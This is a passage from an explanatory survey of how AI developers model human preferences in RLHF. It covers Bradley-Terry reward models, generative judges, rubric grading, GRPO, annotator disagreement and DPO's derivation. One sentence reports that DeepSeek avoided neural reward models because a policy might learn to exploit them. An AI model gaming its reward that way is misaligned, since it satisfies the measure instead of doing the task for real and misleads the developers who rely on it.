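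*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a similar judge but compares all the pairs. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger judge that can also follow written principles, so the developers can change its criteria without retraining it.

These judges are a real replacement for Bradley-Terry because a response's score can depend on which response it is compared with. The training resembles self-play in Nash learning, since the judges compare the policy's responses with one another. However, the reward is an average helpfulness score, not a win rate, so the equilibrium results from the previous section don't apply.

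Other recipes compare every response with a fixed reference answer. NVIDIA switched to this approach for Nemotron 3.5 Super. Its reference answers come from Google's Gemma 4 31B, and the reward is the average of the judge's scores on several criteria. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also uses a fixed reference. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), on Shopee's CompassMax-V3-Thinking, uses a reward of 1 if the judge considers the response at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise, when a reference is available.

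A fixed opponent gives each response a single score for each prompt, so even a judge that can represent cycles trains the policy on an ordinary reward. With the three dice that beat one another in a cycle, if C is the fixed opponent, B wins 5/9 of the time and A wins 4/9, so training favours B over A even though A beats B. In the summarization experiment by Munos and colleagues, a fixed opponent gave the worst policy, but that opponent was the weak starting model, and NVIDIA and StepFun can choose a stronger one.

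### What noise does a judge assume?

The preference model depends on how the developers train the judge. StepFun's method is the closest to Bradley-Terry. StepFun trains its judge on preference pairs with the same logistic loss as a standard reward model, and the judge outputs a confidence score for a response compared with the reference. A Bradley-Terry formula converts this score into a win rate, which becomes the policy's reward.

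This last step changes the policy's incentives even though the noise curve is the same. If the confidence scores are logistic gaps of 2, 4 and 6, the win rates are 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998. Moving from 2 to 4 then adds 0.10 to the reward, and moving from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. A policy trained on the raw scores would gain 2 each time.

A more common method rewards the judge with 1 if it picks the labelled answer and 0 if it doesn't. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, call this kind of training the mainstream approach for generative judges. Suppose 60% of labels favour A and the judge picks A with probability $q$. Its expected reward is

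$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest when $q$ is 1. If 99% of labels favoured A, the best choice of $q$ would also be 1. The judge therefore learns which answer most people prefer, but it has no incentive to learn how many. This requires only that the majority be right, much like the order consistency that Sun, Shen and Ton proposed for scalar rewards. A KL penalty can stop the judge from becoming completely certain, but its remaining uncertainty then depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

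NVIDIA's reward for matching scores has a similar effect. When labels for the same response vary, the prediction with the smallest average absolute error is their median. If 60% of labellers give a ranking of 2 and 40% give a 5, the judge does best by always writing 2, just as it would if the split were 90 to 10.

The size of a reward therefore reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other in a Bradley-Terry model, whereas in NVIDIA's judge it reflects how much better people say the answer is. A small improvement that everyone notices gets a large reward gap under Bradley-Terry and a small one from the judge.

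A judge can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason, because there are only two answers to choose from. Wang and colleagues compared the judges' explanations with those of human labellers. The explanation was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge. The researchers improved accuracy by giving the judge extra reward when its main criticisms matched a person's.

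It is unclear whether generative judges are better overall than standard reward models. Lambert writes that they tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks, while *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which they generalised better than Bradley-Terry models. Both can be true because the benchmarks don't test what happens when a policy trains against the judge.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows how far these measures can diverge. It trained 4-billion-parameter policies with judges of the same size and rated the policies on an Elo scale. With judges that gave only a verdict, the policies peaked at 961 if the judge had been trained and 476 if it hadn't. With judges that reasoned first, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 but later fell to 501, while the untrained judge's policy was at 542 at the same step. In a separate test, the most accurate judge didn't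 produce the best policy.

### Answers checked by programs or written criteria

Some training systems use no model of human preference. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a JetBrains model, explains that the developers didn't need a reward model because a program can check the answer to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek had earlier trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and the right format. The developers avoided a neural reward model because they found that the policy might learn to exploit it.

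Automatic checks don't work for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a language model grade each response against it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models entirely. DeepSeek checks responses with rules or test cases where possible, and has the policy grade the rest using rubrics. It trains the policy to grade and to answer at the same time, and reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations.

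The systems differ in how much detail they keep from the grades. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a specialised Alibaba model that predicts how software environments respond to an agent. Its training system scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria and combines these scores with automatic checks in a ratio of 9 to 1. *AgentOmnia* (2026) reduces both rubric grades and rule checks to 0 or 1.

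Rubrics still contain human preferences, because someone has to decide what a good answer includes. But the developer states those preferences in advance instead of inferring them from labellers' choices, so the method doesn't need a model of how noisy those choices are. Errors come instead from the grader and from criteria the rubric leaves out.

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, combines fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative judges for general conversation. Its description of this combination doesn't name a preference loss, so Bradley-Terry may or may not be part of it.

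Many of these systems train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. In the original version, which *GLM-5* uses for reasoning tasks, each reward $R_i$ becomes

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If 4 of 16 responses pass a test, each of those gets a normalized reward of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change these values. The level and scale of the rewards, which Bradley-Terry comparisons leave undetermined, therefore matter less than they did in the original RLHF recipe. The relative spacing still matters, since rewards of 0, 1 and 4 give a different signal from 0, 1 and 2.

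### Robots and control

Regret and ranking models have been tested mostly in control research, on simulated robots, walking figures and small grids. These studies compare methods, so they provide little evidence of which models companies use in working robots. The usual baseline is still partial return with the logistic curve, as in the tests of Contrastive Preference Learning.

Language models are also replacing human labels in robotics. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, describes a method called GVL, in which a vision-language model reasons about a robot's progress from frames of its attempt and gives a reward for each step. GVL needs no training on the task and no human comparisons, so there is no need to choose between partial return and regret. The original version used Gemini, while *Position* used GPT-5 because it performed better. The ranking model that Katkuri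 and colleagues tested on a robot arm also learned from an AI's judgements.

### The recipes side by side

| System | Labels or criteria | What drives training | Role of Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Pairs with preference strength | Scalar reward model | Used with a margin |
| Llama 3 | Preference pairs | Preference training | Used without the margin |
| Olmo 3 Think | Preference pairs, then automatic checks | DPO, then RLVR | Used in the DPO stage |
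| Nemotron 3 Nano | Scores of 1–5 and rankings of 1–6 | Pairwise judge and automatic checks | Replaced |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Preference data and several criteria | Judge with a fixed opponent, and automatic checks | Replaced |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Preference pairs | Judge with a fixed opponent, and automatic checks | Logistic curve kept |
| CompassMax-V3-Thinking | Preference data | Pass or fail against a reference answer | Replaced |
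| GLM-5 | Not specified | Rules, outcome reward models and judges | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rubrics and a few human annotations | The policy as judge, and automatic checks | None |
| Mellum 2 | Automatic checks | RLVR | None |

In 2026, Bradley-Terry is still the default for scalar reward models and standard DPO, and in common software. It no longer dominates the reinforcement learning stage of large open-weight models, where judges and automatic checks now provide most of the rewards. None of the recipes in the table uses regret, a full-ranking loss, annotator types or training towards a Nash equilibrium.

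## Why has no replacement displaced the default?

Developers rarely explain their choice of preference loss. Meta did say that it dropped the margin term in Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk at larger scale. Explanations of why Bradley-Terry remains the default therefore rely on inference from experiments designed to measure something else. Several are plausible, and most fit some proposed replacements much better than others.

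### Gains shrink when the data match

Replacements can look better than Bradley-Terry because they had better labels or a stronger base model. If that is common, their lead should shrink when both methods use the same labels and base model.

The most careful test involved regression, in which a reward model learns to predict a labeller's rating of a single response, without modelling choice. No published dataset had suited both regression, which needs ratings, and Bradley-Terry, which needs comparisons. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses. Labellers rated each response from 1 to 5, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. Every reward model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

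| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| Judge that reads both responses and picks one | 90.0 |

Ordinary Bradley-Terry trailed regression by 1.5 points. The scaled loss, which counts strong preferences more heavily than slight ones, closed most of that gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the labellers recorded. Training on ratings and then on comparisons gave the best result, and a further adjustment of the model's weights raised it to 94.1. Zhang and colleagues, who trained one network on both tasks at once, give a theoretical reason why ratings help: the more accurately a model predicts each response's score, the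 less often it can misorder a pair. But the test has only 2,985 questions, so sampling error is about half a point and the best few scores are hard to tell apart.

The judge in the last row is the closest to a general preference model, and it did worst. A version that also wrote its reasons scored only 88.1. Wang and colleagues suspect that comparing two responses in one step is harder than scoring each separately. But their training set had only 6,766 pairs, and NVIDIA later had enough success with judges trained by reinforcement learning to use them for its Nemotron 3 models.

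The results for general preference models and rankings also fit this explanation. The embedding model's lead on RewardBench mostly disappeared with a larger base model, and the robot-arm experiments showed no reliable difference between full rankings and pairs. The regret results don't fit, because in the delivery-van study both models learned from the same human labels and the regret model needed fewer of them to produce a good policy.

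### Other choices and errors matter more

Even a real improvement in the preference model might be too small to notice beside the other factors that affect training. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters. Replacing Llama 3 with the best base model of similar size raised scores by 3% to 14%. Starting from an instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B instead of the raw model raised the RewardBench score from 72.9 to 84.2.

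The training algorithm can matter even more. Wang and colleagues trained policies with the ordinary, margin and scaled versions of DPO, and all three scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard. A policy trained using their best reward model and REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 85.0. Its answers were about 45% longer, but it also led by more than 16 points on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* likewise suggests that the most important choice may be whether the policy learns from fresh responses or a fixed dataset.

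Three papers studied inconsistency in the labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. They counted a pair as diverging if labellers disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs with only ties and slight preferences. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) measured how often AI labellers gave conflicting safety labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who contradicted themselves.

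| Dataset | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Pairs on which four labellers diverged | 39% |
| HelpSteer2 | Pairs on which three to five labellers diverged | 24% |
| BeaverTails | Samples on which two AI labellers conflicted | 10–20% |
| PRISM | Near-identical items that one person scored at least 15 points apart out of 100 | 20% |
| PluriHarms | Similar prompts that one person scored at least 15 points apart out of 100 | 36% |

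These rates measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. For example, if four labellers each made independent errors 16% of the time, half of all pairs would have at least one dissenter. In four of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs, the two prompts really did differ in harmfulness, so some of the changes in score were justified. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of scores still moved by more than 15 points.

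Some of the contradictions are hard to explain as considered judgements. One person in PRISM scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. One person in PluriHarms gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for the same dangerous nuclear reactor instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer noise model can't repair such labels, because a response that doesn't reflect a preference carries no information about values. The errors were also systematic. Harm scores were about 13 points lower on average among people who contradicted themselves more often, and removing these people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Whether this filtering produces a better reward model is untested.

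All this suggests that a new noise curve would fix only a small fault in the system, while a mixture of annotator types could address a larger one. Zhang and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause and found that matters of taste or vague prompts influenced more than 75% of them. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while mistakes in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. If people disagree mainly because they want different things, their disagreement is the error that a mixture model tries to remove. The Bradley-Terry models that Zhang and colleagues trained favoured one response about as strongly on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

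Developers can also deal with disagreement by cleaning the data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI labelling combined with human curation matched the original human labels on 87% of objective pairs but only 77% of subjective ones. Reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences learned superficial cues such as formatting. Clearer, verified labels improved scores on every benchmark. Such gains from cleaning give developers less reason to change the loss.

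### How far does a wrong human model mislead?

Keeping the default would be reckless if small errors in the assumed model of people produced large errors in the learned rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether they do in learning from demonstrations, where a person performs a task and the learner infers the reward from the person's actions.

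For any dataset of continuous actions, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. This worst-case construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, which no ordinary human bias would do.

Under a smoothness condition, the expected error has a limit:

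$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, and $D$ is the average KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the logarithm of the assumed probabilities curves as the reward parameters change. Halving $D$, the error in the human model, halves the bound.

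Hong and colleagues tested how the error in the learned reward depends on the accuracy of the assumed model of human behaviour. They used simulated people who underestimated randomness or cared too much about immediate rewards, and demonstrations from 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game in which players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The error fell as the assumed model came closer to the players' real behaviour, with no sign of a sudden failure.

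The study didn't test comparisons, so applying its result to Bradley-Terry is an extrapolation. For a single comparison with preference probability $p$, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, so $2/c$ is 8 for equal rewards, about 113 at a reward gap of 4, and about 44,000 at a gap of 10. At a gap of 1, the KL divergence between the logistic and probit curves is only about 0.0002, so a wrong curve should do little harm when responses are close in quality. When the reward gap is large, the bound guarantees almost nothing. The result is also a reason to keep improving human models, since a more accurate model should lead to more accurate rewards.

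### The default can be right for the wrong reasons

Bradley-Terry training also has a well-defined result when its assumptions fail. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that it finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears. The closest model may still be poor, as with the three dice, where it predicts 50% for every pair.

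The Boltzmann model also holds, however strange human preferences are, when the winning and losing responses come independently from two sources. Suppose a good generator writes answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, while a bad one writes A 20% of the time and B 80%. If a developer pairs one answer from each and always labels the good generator's answer the winner, A beats B with probability 0.48 and B beats A with probability 0.08. Among pairs that contain both answers, A wins 86% of the time, exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts for rewards of $\ln(0.6/0.2)$ and $\ln(0.4/0.8)$. This kind of synthetic data fits the default by construction, but the rewards describe the difference between the two generators rather than what people like.

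Bradley-Terry training generally violates two principles from voting theory because it ranks responses by their average win rate. Condorcet consistency requires that a response rank first if it wins a majority against each alternative. Pairwise majority consistency requires the final ranking to match all the majority preferences whenever some ranking can. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well anyway.

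One explanation is that labels are expensive, so developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair. The recorded win rate for each pair is then either 0% or 100%, so averaging a response's win rates amounts to counting its wins. For example, a response that beats two of its three rivals averages 67%. Ranking responses by the number of rivals they beat is the Copeland rule, which satisfies both principles.

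The theorem requires that exactly one labeller judge every possible pair of responses to a prompt, and it treats each response's reward as a separate number. When several people judge each pair, a developer can restore the guarantee by taking a majority vote first. In the earlier example of two labellers who rank the responses A, B, C and three who rank them C, A, B, the majority vote puts C first, while pooling all the comparisons puts A first.

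This explains RLHF's success only in part, because one person's label may not match the majority preference of the population. If 60% of people prefer A to each of three other responses, and a different person judges each pair, A wins all three recorded comparisons only 22% of the time. The guarantee applies to the labels, so it is little guide to what everyone else prefers. It is also trivial in the many datasets that have just two responses per prompt. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental" and warn that it may disappear as developers collect more labels per pair. Taking a majority vote over those labels would hide the differences of taste that Zhang and colleagues found.

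The default also tolerates some errors for reasons that don't depend on counting votes. Best-of-N sampling only needs the reward model to rank responses correctly, and in control tasks, a developer who mistakes a learned advantage function for a reward function can still get a good policy.

### Training methods need a difference in rewards

Some popular methods would have to change fundamentally to work without rewards. DPO is the clearest case. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the best policy under a KL penalty:

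$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\lambda)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\exp(r(y')/\lambda).$$

The normalising term $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Calculating it for text is impractical, because the sum runs over every possible response. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \lambda \log Z.$$

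The $\lambda \log Z$ term in the reward is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so this term cancels. DPO then applies the logistic function to the remaining difference, which is $\lambda$ times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, $\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$.

Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0. If the reference policy picks each half the time and $\lambda$ is 1, the best policy picks A with probability 0.73. The log-ratios are 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z = 0.62$, so subtracting one from the other cancels this offset and gives the true reward difference of 1. DPO can therefore train the policy on comparisons without calculating $Z$.

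The unknown term also cancels without the logistic curve. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes three methods that apply different losses to the same difference $z$: DPO uses $-\ln\sigma(z)$, IPO uses $(z-1)^2$ and SLiC uses $\max(0, 1-z)$. At $z = 3$, these losses are 0.05, 4 and 0, so IPO pulls the difference back towards 1 while SLiC leaves it unchanged. The term cancels for full rankings too, because at each pick in the Plackett-Luce formula it multiplies the numerator and every part of the denominator by the same factor. Contrastive Preference Learning handles the regret model, and a mixture model can be fitted by training one DPO policy per annotator type.

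A cyclic model doesn't fit DPO's formula, because no set of rewards has differences that match the model's predictions. The Nash equilibrium policy doesn't help, because its log-ratios give how often each response beats that policy, not how often one response beats another. With the three dice and a reference policy that picks each equally often, the equilibrium equals the reference. All the log-ratios are then 0, so DPO's formula would predict 1/2 for every pair, when the true figure is 5/9. Methods that aim for the equilibrium therefore need comparisons from another source, such as a separate preference model.

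Compatibility explains why Nash learning is hard to adopt better than it explains why the logistic curve persists, since a developer could replace the curve by changing one line of code. It also doesn't always determine what developers adopt. Several large open-weight developers adopted generative judges, which required far more engineering than a new loss function.

### Missing labels and narrow tests

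Researchers can't test a model of annotator types on data that doesn't show who gave each label. Lambert observes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone reduces comparisons to a chosen and a rejected response before training. Few open models come with their human preference data, and contracts with labelling companies often restrict its release.

MultiPref is an exception, with four labels for each of its 10,461 pairs and a record of who gave each label and how strong the preference was. But MultiPref and HelpSteer2 both first appeared with only the combined labels. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual ones with help from the datasets' creators. Even MultiPref has limits. Kaufmann and colleagues wanted to imitate ordinary data by keeping one label per pair, but a small random sample could have left some annotators with a single comparison, so they had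 to select whole annotators instead.

Cleaning preference data can also remove the evidence that would favour a replacement. Before training, Wang and colleagues dropped the 10% of HelpSteer2-Preference tasks with the widest disagreement and another 22% on which the average preference was close to zero. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A mixture model or a model that allows ties would differ most from Bradley-Terry on the removed pairs, so the best-matched comparison used data selected to suit a single reward.

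This explanation fits public research better than company practice. A company that hires its own labellers can easily record their identities, but nobody outside the company knows whether it does.

The standard tests are narrow as well. RewardBench checks only whether the preferred response gets the higher score. A model that gives every preferred response a 51% chance of winning scores 100%, and so does one that gives them all 99%, so the test can't detect whether a different noise curve makes the reward gaps more accurate. Modeling cyclic preferences doesn't improve the score because the test treats each pair separately, and modeling minority preferences doesn't because each pair has one official answer. Regret-based models have no advantage either, since the test compares complete replies.

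Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because it stands in for the quality of the trained policy, which in turn stands in for what people want. Accuracy can also depend more on the source of the test labels than on the loss. Wang and colleagues' best model came within 2.2 points of a Skywork model on difficult chat questions labelled by people, but trailed it by 11 to 19 points on those labelled by GPT-4, possibly because the Skywork model's training data included GPT-4's judgements.

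Better tests might reveal advantages in the proposed replacements, but the existing evidence is mixed. The embedding model generally did worse than Bradley-Terry when researchers used it to train policies and corrected for answer length.

### What each replacement costs

| Proposal | Extra data | Extra computation | Change to policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other noise curves | None for a fixed curve; varied comparisons to estimate one | Almost none for a fixed curve; repeated refitting or stored comparisons for an estimated one | None with a reward model; a new loss in DPO |
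| Full rankings | Rankings of at least three responses | Little | None with a reward model; a ranking loss in DPO |
| Regret | Segments with their states and actions; for some methods, a record of the policy behind each one | Planning for many reward functions, or more memory for long segments if the policy learns directly | None with a reward function; direct training on segments in Contrastive Preference Learning |
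| Annotator types | Labeller identities with several labels each, or choices among at least three responses | A reward model or policy for each type, refitted several times | A rule for combining the types, or a way to match users to policies |
| General preference models with Nash learning | None beyond pairs; repeated labels to confirm cycles | Comparisons between responses throughout training | An opponent that changes during training, in place of a fixed reward |

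Cost alone does not explain why the Boltzmann model remains the default, because a different noise curve would be inexpensive to adopt. Developers also accept heavy computation when they expect a benefit. A scalar reward model needs about as much computation per response as generating one token, while a judge that explains its choice can need as much as generating hundreds. Data may be a harder constraint than computation. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about \$500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away, so a method that needs several labels from each person starts at a disadvantage.

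No experiment has tested why developers keep the default, so explaining why a particular proposal hasn't replaced it requires judgement. Alternative noise curves and full rankings probably haven't replaced it because their gains are small. For rankings, this explanation has some direct support from theory and robot tasks. The evidence for noise curves comes mostly from calculations and simulated labellers, since nobody has measured the curve that real labellers follow when they compare chatbot answers.

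The regret model has stronger support from human data, but its main advantage is in judging partial behaviour. Most chatbot training compares complete replies to the same prompt, and the regret and reward models make the same predictions for these comparisons. In robotics, the more likely obstacles to adopting regret are the computation that planning requires and the surprisingly good results of the standard method, although no large study with human labels has compared the two approaches on real robots.

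Labellers often disagree, mostly over matters of taste, and this problem is well documented. Modelling annotator types would address it but is hard to do, because public data rarely identifies the labellers and someone has to decide whose preferences should count for more. Nash learning, by contrast, has working algorithms, but researchers have not measured how often human preferences over chatbot answers form stable cycles. A developer therefore can't tell whether replacing the reward would solve a problem that its labellers have.
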